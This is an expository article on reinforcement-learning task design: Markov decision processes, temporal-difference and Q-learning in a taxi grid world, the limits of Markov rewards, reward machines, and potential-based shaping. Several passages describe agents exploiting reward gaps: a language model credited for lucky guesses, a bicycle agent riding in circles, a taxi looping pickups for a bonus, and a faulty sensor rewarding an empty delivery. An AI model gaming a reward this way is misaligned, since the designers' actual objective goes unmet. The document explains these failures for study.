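# Reward specification and task boundaries in reinforcement learning

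## The parts of a reinforcement learning task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, without being shown the right move. A training procedure changes the program so that behaviour with a high total score becomes more likely. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robot arms and process control, and more recently to language models that solve mathematics problems, write code and operate software tools. Because training optimises only the score, what the program learns depends a good deal on how the designer writes the scoring rule and on when scoring starts and stops.

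Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard account in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state (the transition) and returns a reward, which is a single number. Transitions may be random, in which case the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A problem of this form is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

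Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and the computation of the reward. They put the reward outside the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. This is a stipulation about the model, and a real computer system may not satisfy it.

### The taxi world

A toy problem makes the vocabulary easier to remember. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a taxi on a five-by-five grid with a few walls. Four squares are coloured red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits on one of these squares and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi starts on a random square and has six actions: north, south, east, west, Pickup and Putdown. There are 25 positions for the taxi, five for the passenger (the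 four coloured squares and the taxi itself) and four destinations, which makes 500 states.

Every action earns a reward of −1. A successful delivery adds 20, and a Pickup or Putdown in the wrong place earns −10. If the taxi drives into a wall, it stays where it is and receives the usual −1. Delivery ends the episode (one run of the task from a start state to an end), and the environment then resets. Most people now run the *Taxi* environment from Gymnasium, a software library of test environments. This version differs in small ways. For example, the passenger never starts at the destination, which leaves 300 possible starts.

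Without the bonus and the fines, the reward is −1 for every step until delivery. This rule alone favours the right behaviour, because the quickest delivery has the highest total reward.

### Return, discount and value

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may specify a single action, such as going north when the passenger is aboard and the destination is to the north, or it may assign probabilities to the actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward. If the taxi is carrying the passenger and is three squares from the destination with no wall in the way, three moves and a Putdown give a return of −4. A policy that takes six extra steps before the Putdown gets a return of −10.

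A plain sum works when every episode ends. Some tasks never do, such as running a chemical plant, and there the sum can grow without limit: +1 per step for ever is infinite, whatever the agent does. The usual remedy is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

With γ below 1, a constant reward of +1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts toward the return. Setting γ = 0.9 changes the taxi's return from −4 to −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729, or about −3.44.

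The value function gives, for each state, the expected return from that state onward under a particular policy. For example, the value of "passenger aboard, three squares away" under the direct policy is −4 without discounting. The value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. This is the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman.

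### Learning a value from the next value

The agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. One way is to finish the trip, add up what it cost and average over many trips. The other way uses the Bellman relation to learn after every single step, without waiting for the end. Write V(s) for the current estimate of a state's value, r for the reward just received and s′ for the state just reached. The update is

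V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. The quantity r + γV(s′) serves as a slightly better informed guess at the value of s, since one step of it is now fact, and the update moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. This is temporal-difference learning, TD for short. The use of one estimate to correct another is bootstrapping.

Two states of the taxi world show how the information travels. In the first, the passenger is aboard and the taxi is one square from the destination. In the second, the taxi stands on the destination and has only the Putdown left. The true values are −2 and −1. Let both estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and no discounting, and let the taxi drive the same way each time:

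| After trip | One square away | On the destination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −1.375 | −0.875 |
| in the long run | −2 | −1 |

On the first trip, the state one square away gains nothing from its neighbour, whose estimate is still 0. From the second trip on, the negative reward for the Putdown spreads backward, and over many trips it reaches the far corners of the grid. Errors spread the same way, so if the update uses a wrong value for whatever lies beyond the last step, the estimates for all the earlier states will be wrong too. This is why the treatment of an episode's end matters so much to algorithms that bootstrap.

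Values alone do not yet say which way to turn. Q-learning, one of the algorithms that Dietterich builds on, therefore keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, and puts the best available next action into the update:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The agent can then pick the action with the highest estimate. Dietterich cites proofs that the table converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The guarantee concerns the return, so it holds for whatever reward function the designer wrote.

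### Separating the task from the environment

An MDP, as most textbooks present it, bundles together two quite different things: how the world works and what someone would like done in it. Martha White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, took them apart. Her environment consists of the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, and nothing else. A task sits on top of it and has four components:

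- a set of policies under consideration, for example all those that a given neural network can represent;
- a reward function, which assigns a number to each transition from a state s by an action a to a next state s′;
- a discount γ(s, a, s′), which may differ from one transition to the next;
- an "interest" function, which weights the states by how much good performance there matters.

The same office building can be used for two tasks, reaching the kitchen and reaching the conference room. A taxi grid can be used for the delivery task and also for a pure prediction task, such as estimating how likely the taxi is to hit a wall under its current policy.

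The variable discount is the unusual part, and White explains it with a chain of three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The agent starts in s₁, can go left or right, and receives a reward of −1 per step. Going right from s₃ completes the task. The older convention ends the task with an absorbing state, an extra state that leads only back to itself and always gives a reward of 0. This produces the correct return, but the agent can never leave the absorbing state to begin another episode, so in practice the software moves it back to the start.

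White makes going right from s₃ an ordinary transition to s₁, without adding a state, and sets the discount on that transition to 0. The discount is 1 everywhere else. Her definition of the return multiplies each reward by the discounts on all the transitions before it, so a single zero removes all later rewards from the return. For an agent that always goes right, the three states have the correct values of −3, −2 and −1. When the agent goes right from s₃, the term γV(s′) in the update is 0, so the estimate moves towards the last reward alone. The agent is then already in s₁ and starts its next attempt from there.

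White shows that the zero discount can't be attached to a state instead of a transition unless one adds an extra state. If it applies on arrival in s₃, going right from s₂ appears to be worth −1 although another step remains, and the value of the next episode leaks into s₃. If it applies on arrival in s₁, the final step gets the right value, but stepping back from s₂ to s₁ is also treated as an ending. Stepping back then appears to be worth −1, although an agent that did so and then walked straight to the goal would get a return of −4. Going forward from s₂ is worth −2, so an agent that acted on these values would back away from the goal. White saw a taxi agent get stuck near the pickup point for the same reason.

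The chain shows that the end of an episode is part of the task. The world only moves the agent from s₃ to s₁, and the designer decides that the episode ends there. Sutton and Barto make a related point about balancing a pole on a moving cart. A designer can reward long balancing either by giving +1 for every step the pole stays up and ending the episode when it falls, or by letting the task run forever with a discount and a reward of −1 per fall.

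Even with the environment settled, the designer of the taxi task still has several decisions to make. The reward could be −1 per step, Dietterich's version with its bonus and penalties, or one that also rewards picking up the passenger. The episode ends at delivery, but Gymnasium's version can also cut it off after 200 steps, and a learning algorithm can treat that time limit as a true end or as an interruption. The training horizon is how far ahead a reward can lie and still influence what the agent learns now, and it depends on the discount and the length of the episodes. Finally, the designer can keep the task whole or split it into subtasks, as Dietterich does with Get and Put, which each have their own goal and end.

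### A language model as the agent

The same vocabulary carries over to language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Only the contents of the boxes change:

| | Taxi world | Model answering a question | Model working with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | random square, passenger waiting | the prompt | the prompt |
| State | taxi, passenger, destination | prompt and text so far | prompt, past actions and tool outputs |
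| Action | a move, Pickup or Putdown | one token | a whole reply, code edit or tool call |
| End | delivery | end token or length limit | a "finish" action or a limit on turns |
| Reward | −1 at every step | a grader's score at the end | a grader's score at the end |

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the setup for tasks with a single answer. The grader, a program that checks the final answer, gives 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and every earlier token earns 0. If the model has not stopped by the length limit, the episode ends and the grader checks what the model has written so far. Without discounting (γ = 1), the expected return is the probability of a correct answer. *Hista and Numca* (2026) also sets γ to 1. In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the horizon is the token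 budget, the number of tokens within which the model must reach its answer.

When a language model uses tools, the natural unit of action is larger than a single token. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an entire tool call as one action, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) does the same for replies and code edits. Tools also change how the next state is determined. If the model only writes text, the next state is just the old text plus the new token, but if it runs a command, the next state also depends on the output the environment returns. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which covers software-engineering agents, therefore defines the state as the prompt plus the full history of calls and outputs. It also lets the agent end its episode early by calling "finish".

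The taxi gets a reward after every step, but a language model may write thousands of tokens before it gets one. Many training methods therefore drop the step-by-step value update and compare whole attempts, as *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) explains. The model answers the same prompt several times. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and it applies to every token of that attempt. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each token of the successful attempt gets about +1.7 and each token of the others about −0.6. Mistaken steps in the successful attempt also get +1.7. If all four fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

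### The reward function and the intended objective

The reward function may not capture the intended objective, which is what the designer wants the agent to achieve. The reward function is the rule that produces the reward numbers, and training responds only to that rule. Sutton and Barto say the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". They would reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and still lose the game.

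A reward can easily fail to capture what the designer wants. *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* includes an exercise in which a designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discount, and finds that it stops improving. This is probably because the return is exactly 1 whether the robot escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward doesn't reflect the designer's preference for a fast escape. A reward of −1 per step fixes the problem by giving faster escapes a higher return.

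The taxi task also has this kind of gap. A real passenger would object to a driver who hits walls, but under Dietterich's rules a collision gets the same −1 reward as any other step. The agent learns to avoid walls only because hitting them wastes time, and if hitting a wall ever saved a step, the best policy would hit it. With a language model, a grader that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. When an agent scores well through such a gap but fails the intended objective, researchers call this reward hacking.

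## What a reward function can and cannot express

In the taxi world, a reward of −1 per step is enough to make delivery the best policy. Many researchers assume that some reward function would do the same for any goal. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Michael Littman has put forward the same claim. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopts the hypothesis as a working assumption and notes that it deserves a more thorough philosophical treatment.

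*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) pairs the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. In 2021, David Silver, Sutton and others made the related claim that reward maximisation is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities.

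The reward hypothesis does not specify what counts as a goal or what the reward may depend on. The standard reward function is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Most of the negative results below concern Markov rewards.

### Three meanings of "task"

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. They consider three forms that Alice's task might take:

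- A set of acceptable policies. A reward function captures the task if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest value from the start state and every other policy has a lower one.
- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. The values must rank the policies as Alice does.
- An ordering of trajectories, that is, of sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. The returns must rank them as Alice does. For example, Alice may want a robot to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps or else just reach a subgoal in under twenty.

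Naming the best policy would be simpler, but it leaves out how the other policies compare. Abel and colleagues give the example of a textbook grid with a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still forever, and the person setting the task presumably has a preference.

Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three forms there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures.

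### Picking a direction and keeping to it

One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may choose any direction but must then stick to it. The proof is short if the grid is a ring of squares, where the agent can keep going left or right forever. Let γ be below 1, and suppose that some Markov reward makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal from the starting square.

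An agent that always goes left passes through every square, and it must be acting optimally from each of them. If something better were available from square 4, the agent could go left as far as square 4 and then switch, which would beat "always left" from the start. So under "always left" every square s has the highest value that any policy can give it, V\*(s). The same argument works for "always right". In every square, therefore,

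V\*(s) = r(s, left) + γV\*(left neighbour) = r(s, right) + γV\*(right neighbour)

Any policy that goes left in some squares and right in others is also optimal. In each square, one of these two equalities applies to the action the policy takes, so V\* satisfies the policy's Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the policy's value is V\*.

One such policy goes right from square 1 and left from square 2, so it moves back and forth between them forever. It ties with the two policies that Alice wanted. She can't penalise the agent for turning round, because the reward function's input doesn't include the direction the agent came from.

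This example depends partly on the ring. In a corridor with dead ends and a start in the middle, Alice could penalize every left step in the right half and every right step in the left half. Neither intended policy would ever receive a penalty, but an agent that turned round would.

A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express every ordering of trajectories. Suppose an agent chooses between actions a and b twice in a row, and the first choice doesn't affect the state in which it makes the second. Alice wants the two choices to differ. Each return is the reward for the first choice plus γ times the reward for the second. The returns of "a then b" and "b then a" have the same sum as those of "a then a" and "b then b", because each pair of trajectories includes each action once as the first choice and once as the second. The two trajectories Alice prefers therefore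 can't both have higher returns than the other two, whatever the discount.

Abel and colleagues tested how often a task has no reward function that captures it. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that captured them, and such failures became more frequent as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. This shows that the counterexamples aren't isolated cases, but it is a poor guide to how often a real designer will meet one, since designers don't choose tasks by drawing policies at random.

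The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. A designer's requirements for how policies should compare are therefore linear inequalities in the rewards, and a linear program can either find suitable rewards or show that none exist, in polynomial time. But the designer must already know the transition probabilities and be able to list the relevant policies or trajectories, and a designer who knows that much often has little need for a learning agent.

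### When a Markov reward does suffice

Bowling and colleagues approach the question from the other side and ask what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles that yield one history or another with given probabilities. Four of their five conditions are the classical ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

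- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then at some odds a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

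If preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher expected utility. The change in utility at each step can then serve as a reward of sorts, since these changes add up to the utility of the whole history. But computing them may require a complete memory of that history.

The fifth condition removes the need for memory. Take two histories A and B and put the same step t in front of both. The difference in utility between them must then shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on the step:

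u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there is a Markov reward r(t) for which u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h. Here u is the return with White's variable discount. The preferences also determine the discount, so the designer can't choose it separately.

The two-choice task breaks the fifth condition. After a, Alice prefers b, and after b, she prefers a. Since γ(t) can't be negative, adding a step in front can shrink or erase a preference but can't reverse it.

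One can reject the conditions. Completeness is doubtful if some values, such as justice and mercy, are incomparable. People also often violate the classical conditions, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave doesn't determine what goals they can rationally state. That seems fair, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the conditions even as ideals.

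Constraints are a harder case. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest profit subject to an average safety score of at least 0, and consider some invented numbers:

| Plan | Profit | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | +1 |
| coin flip between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| coin flip between B and C | 1.5 | 0 |

Suppose a firm wants to make as much money as possible while keeping an average within a limit. It prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. If a coin flip mixes each of them with C, both mixtures are allowed, and the firm prefers the one containing B because it makes more money. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Csaba Szepesvári raised constrained problems as a challenge to the reward hypothesis in 2020, and Bowling and colleagues answer that such objectives don't always fit their notion of a goal. The disagreement is over whether a limit on an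 average is a legitimate thing to want, not over the mathematics, and many engineers would say that it is legitimate.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

The five conditions are hard to check for a practical task. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead determine directly whether Markov rewards can express three families of tasks that designers care about. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, and the reward must therefore give the right preferences among the imperfect policies that training might produce. This standard is more demanding than requiring one particular policy to rank highest. Some Markov reward can always meet that weaker requirement if the policy always takes the same action in the same state.

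Suppose a taxi firm has separate rewards for safety, punctuality and energy use. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the firm's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express a rule that puts safety first and uses punctuality only to break ties, a rule that judges each policy by its worst score, or a rule that maximises punctuality subject to a minimum level of safety. A very large weight on safety comes close to putting safety first, but a big enough gain in punctuality will still outweigh a small loss of safety.

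**Risk.** Many people would take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function, one that flattens out as its input grows, to the payoff. With the square root, the sure 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ of 0.5 or more, a designer can't write a second Markov reward function whose return is the square root of the first one's, because two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories alike have returns that differ only by a shift and a change of scale. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward can't depend on that amount.

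The impossibility applies to rewards that must work for all conceivable trajectories. In a particular environment most of those trajectories can't happen, so a suitable reward may exist. If the states form a tree, for instance, only one route leads to each state, so the agent's past can be determined from its current state. Skalse and Abate consider this of little practical use, since the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would stop working in any other.

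The instruction "You should always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. In any one environment, the designer can list the states from which the start is out of reach and penalize the agent for entering them. But no single reward function expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what the agent could do. This matters when an agent trains in a simulation and is then deployed in the real world, where the states with no way back may be different.

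Skalse and Abate add that special-purpose reinforcement learning algorithms already exist for some tasks in each of the three families. The limits apply to a single Markov reward, and a designer can get around many of them by changing the algorithm.

### The same penalty in a different environment

The right reward function can also depend on the environment for tasks that look much simpler. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that suits them all. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a small change in the environment is enough to make a reward function unsuitable.

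Suppose a robot has to reach a goal, and the designer wants the highest chance of it getting there without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision with a table. The robot can take a bumpy route, which passes through a bad state for one step and then leads to the goal, or a slippery route. On the slippery route, the robot slips into a bad state with probability p and stays there forever. Otherwise, it reaches the goal without a collision, as fast as on the bumpy route. The bumpy route always includes a collision, so the designer prefers the slippery one for any p below 1.

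The obvious reward function pays +1 at the goal and −c for each step in a bad state. With γ = 0.8, being stuck for ever costs c/(1 − 0.8) = 5c. Counted from the step after the choice, the returns are

bumpy: −c + 0.8

slippery: 0.8(1 − p) − 5pc

At p = 0.1, the slippery route has the higher return as long as c is above 0.16. At p = 0.3, its expected penalty is 1.5c, which is more than the bumpy route's c, and it also reaches the goal less often. Raising c only widens the gap, so no penalty makes the robot choose the slippery route. The designer still wants the robot to take that route, but the bumpy route now has the higher return.

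This happens because the return depends on the expected number of steps the agent spends in bad states, while the designer cares only whether it ever visits one.

Littman and colleagues therefore propose writing the task in a language whose meaning stays the same across environments. They start from linear temporal logic, which combines statements about the current state with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The robot's task is "not bad until goal". The taxi's task is "eventually the passenger is aboard, and from then on eventually delivered". The agent then maximises the probability that the formula comes true.

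Taken literally, such formulas can be impossible to learn. Suppose the task is "always stay in the good state", and one action keeps the agent there with probability 1 and another with probability 0.999999. The first action never fails, but an agent that keeps choosing the second is certain to fail eventually. No fixed number of trials is enough to tell the two actions apart, because the second probability could always be closer to 1. Littman and colleagues introduce a geometric version of the logic (the "GLTL" of the title) in which each operator has a small fixed chance of expiring at every step. "Always" then means "until the operator expires", and a small error in the estimated probabilities causes only a limited error in the result.

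An agent can be trained on a formula by converting the formula into extra states that track its progress, such as whether the robot has been in a bad state yet. The reward function can then give a reward for reaching the goal only if no collision has happened on the way. With this reward, the slippery route has the higher return for every p below 1.

### Reward machines

The same kind of record would help with the ring. But a reward that may depend on the entire history is hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories explodes with their length. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, settle for a small, fixed amount of memory. Their reward machine has four parts:

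- a finite set of machine states, one of which is the starting state;
- a list of events, together with a labelling function that reports which events are true at each step of the environment;
- a transition rule, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events;
- a reward for each transition. In the general definition this is a whole reward function, and in the simple version just a number.

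Take a stripped-down taxi world in which the passenger always waits on red and always wants to go to blue, and let the environment's state be the taxi's square and nothing else. There are two events. "Collected" is true when the taxi performs Pickup on red, and "dropped" when it performs Putdown on blue. The machine is as follows:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
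| waiting | collected | aboard | −1 |
| waiting | anything else | waiting | −1 |
| aboard | dropped | finished | +20 |
| aboard | anything else | aboard | −1 |

A Putdown on the blue square earns +20 with the passenger aboard and −1 without. If the state is only the taxi's square, no Markov reward can make this distinction, because the square and the action are the same in both cases. Adding the machine state to the square makes the reward Markov again, but there are then 50 states instead of 25, not counting those with the machine state "finished", where the episode is over.

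Such machines also handle the other examples. On the ring, the machine has states for "no move yet", "going left" and "going right", and any change of direction gives a reward of −1. The robot's machine switches from "clean" to "failed" at the first collision and gives a reward for reaching the goal only in "clean".

A reward machine with a single state can express any ordinary Markov reward, so using reward machines doesn't reduce the range of rewards a designer can specify. Their finite memory sets the upper limit. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes this limit using regular expressions, the patterns that a finite-state machine can recognise. A reward machine can express sequences, loops and conditions, but it can't keep an unlimited count. Designers don't have to draw the machine by hand, since software can translate some other task languages, including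 versions of temporal logic, into one.

Giving the reward memory resolves some of the problems with the reward hypothesis, but not all. It repairs failures of Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition, which the two-choice task breaks. It also handles square-root caution, because the reward can be the increase in the square root of the total so far, though a machine can produce this reward exactly only if that total takes finitely many values. Memory doesn't help with the taxi firm's limit on average safety, since even a reward that depends on the whole history requires independence. Nor does it help with "always be able to return", because a history doesn't record what could have happened. One could add an event called "no way back", but then whoever writes the labelling function has to know the environment in advance.

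### One policy for each machine state

Since the pair of environment state and machine state makes an ordinary MDP, ordinary Q-learning will work on it. Toro Icarte and colleagues noticed that an agent with access to the machine can do better. Their method, Q-learning for reward machines, keeps a separate table of estimates q for each machine state, and hence a separate policy for each. After every step in the environment, from s to s′ by action a, it updates all the tables. For each machine state u, it works out what reward the machine would have given in u and which machine state u′ would have followed, and then applies

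q_u(s, a) ← (1 − α) q_u(s, a) + α [ r + γ max q_u′(s′, a′) ]

Suppose that early in training, with all estimates at 0 and α at 0.5, the empty taxi performs a Putdown on blue. The step is wasted, so the entry for this square and action in the "waiting" table falls to −0.5. In "aboard", the same action would have earned +20 and ended the task, so the corresponding entry in that table rises to 10, and the taxi starts learning to deliver a passenger before it has ever picked one up.

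Toro Icarte and colleagues give a short proof that the method converges to an optimal policy when it uses tables, even though each table learns from steps that never took place in its machine state. The separate tables are slices of one big table over pairs of environment state and machine state. The machine state doesn't affect how the taxi moves, so the s′ that the agent observed has the same probability in every machine state. Each imagined step is therefore a valid sample from the combined MDP, and the standard proof for Q-learning applies under its usual conditions. The guarantee doesn't hold when neural networks replace the tables.

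Methods that train each part of a task separately, such as those using options (subtask policies with their own rules for starting and stopping), often don't guarantee the best policy for the whole task. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' test world, an agent fetches coffee and takes it to an office. A subtask policy trained to get coffee as fast as possible goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if using another one would make the whole trip shorter. In Q-learning for reward machines, the update for the step that reaches the coffee includes the value of the reward machine's next state at that location, so the agent also learns to account for the walk to the office.

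The experimental results match the theory. On four tasks in this office world, with 30 runs each, the new method soon found optimal policies, while the hierarchical methods settled on worse ones and plain Q-learning hadn't found an optimal policy by the end of training. The new method also did better than the others in a world of moving balls that required neural networks. The researchers chose these small worlds themselves, and in each one someone had written a correct machine beforehand.

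### Subtasks in any order, and labels that have to be right

Reward machines get harder to write as tasks grow. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, 2023) lets one machine call another, so the designer doesn't have to write out a recurring part of the task each time. A different problem arises when the subtasks can be done in any order. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025), an agent has to bring boxes to a station one at a time, in whatever order is quickest. The machine has to keep track of which boxes are left, and ten boxes have 1,024 possible subsets and about 3.6 million possible orders.

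Levina and colleagues shrink the problem in stages. The designer writes a compact "numeric" machine, which has only a counter for the remaining boxes. An agent can't learn from it directly because a single machine state covers many stages of the job. Software therefore unrolls it into a full machine and gives each state an agenda, the set of subtasks still to do. States with the same agenda share one set of estimates, so the software can merge them. Finally, a state with several boxes on its agenda splits into "coupled" states, one per box, which the agent occupies at the same time. The agent learns separately how to reach each box. To choose the next one, it compares the fewest steps in which it has ever finished the job from each coupled state. If that is 10 for box 2 and 12 for box 1, it fetches box 2. Levina and colleagues report that this scales better than earlier reward-machine algorithms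 on long tasks with unordered parts.

They also state the assumption, shared by all this work, that the agent can always tell correctly whether an event is true. The box example shows how this can fail even with perfect sensors. Once the agent has taken box 1, later visits to its empty square no longer trigger the event "box 1 collected". If the agent then imagines being at an earlier stage of the job, with the box still to fetch, it concludes that there is nothing to collect there. The imagined step is wrong, and the convergence proof no longer covers it.

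Faulty sensors do more direct damage. Suppose the taxi registers "collected" whenever its door opens and closes on red, whether or not anyone gets in. The machine then moves to "aboard" even though the taxi is empty, and a Putdown on blue earns +20. If the passenger is slow to board, the policy with the highest return leaves without them.

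## Rewards for partial progress

Even a reward function that expresses the task correctly can be hard to learn from. Suppose the taxi earns +1 for a delivery and 0 for every other step. This reward is correct because the taxi can score only by doing what the designer wants. But if every estimate in a Q-learning table starts at 0, each update before the first delivery leaves them at 0. The taxi has to complete a whole trip by luck before it learns anything, and the value of that delivery then spreads back only about one step per trip.

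Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid from one corner to the opposite one through a single gap in a line of lava. A step into the lava ended the episode with a reward of 0. Agents that earned a reward only at the goal soon learned to avoid the lava, but more than a fifth of their final episodes still ran out of time. In 88% of those failures the agent never crossed the line, because it hadn't found the gap.

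Designers therefore often add a shaping reward, an extra reward F for partial progress, and train the agent on the sum of F and the original reward. The name comes from animal training. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that B. F. Skinner had to reward a rat for any movement towards a lever to teach it to push the lever.

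### Riding in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used a shaping reward to teach an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres, according to Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It collected reward on the part of each circle where it approached the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

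The same fault is easy to calculate in the taxi world. If the taxi receives −1 per step until delivery, with no fines, we might add +5 for every pickup because a taxi with its passenger aboard is closer to finishing. A pickup then earns +4, and putting the passenger down again on the same square earns −1, so the taxi can repeat these two steps forever and gain 3 each time. If the destination is three squares away, picking up the passenger and driving straight there earns 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. With γ = 0.99, the endless loop is worth about 151 and the direct delivery about 0.1, so a better learning algorithm would only find the loop sooner.

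Dietterich's −10 for a misplaced Putdown would turn each round of the loop into a loss of 6, but whether the loop loses reward depends on the size of the bonus. With +12 per pickup, it would be profitable again. The designer could also reward only the first pickup, which requires some memory, such as a reward machine's. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, notes that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which trajectories the agent prefers. For example, a taxi may fetch a distant passenger for the bonus when it would do better to ignore them.

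Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the bicycle's problem on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. They gave the agent a bonus of +1 for every step right or down and nothing for a step left or up. In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent on average got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it learned to go back and earn the bonus again.

### Rewarding the change in a potential

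Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that doesn't have this fault. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough measure of how close the state is to success. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a better state earns a reward, and moving back takes that reward away. The theorem shows that adding an F of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any environment and for any potential, and that no other form of F does so in every environment.

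The proof of the first half needs only a sum. Over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0 and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions can't change the potential of its starting state, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and keeps the policies in the same order. A policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping reward is therefore also nearly optimal without it.

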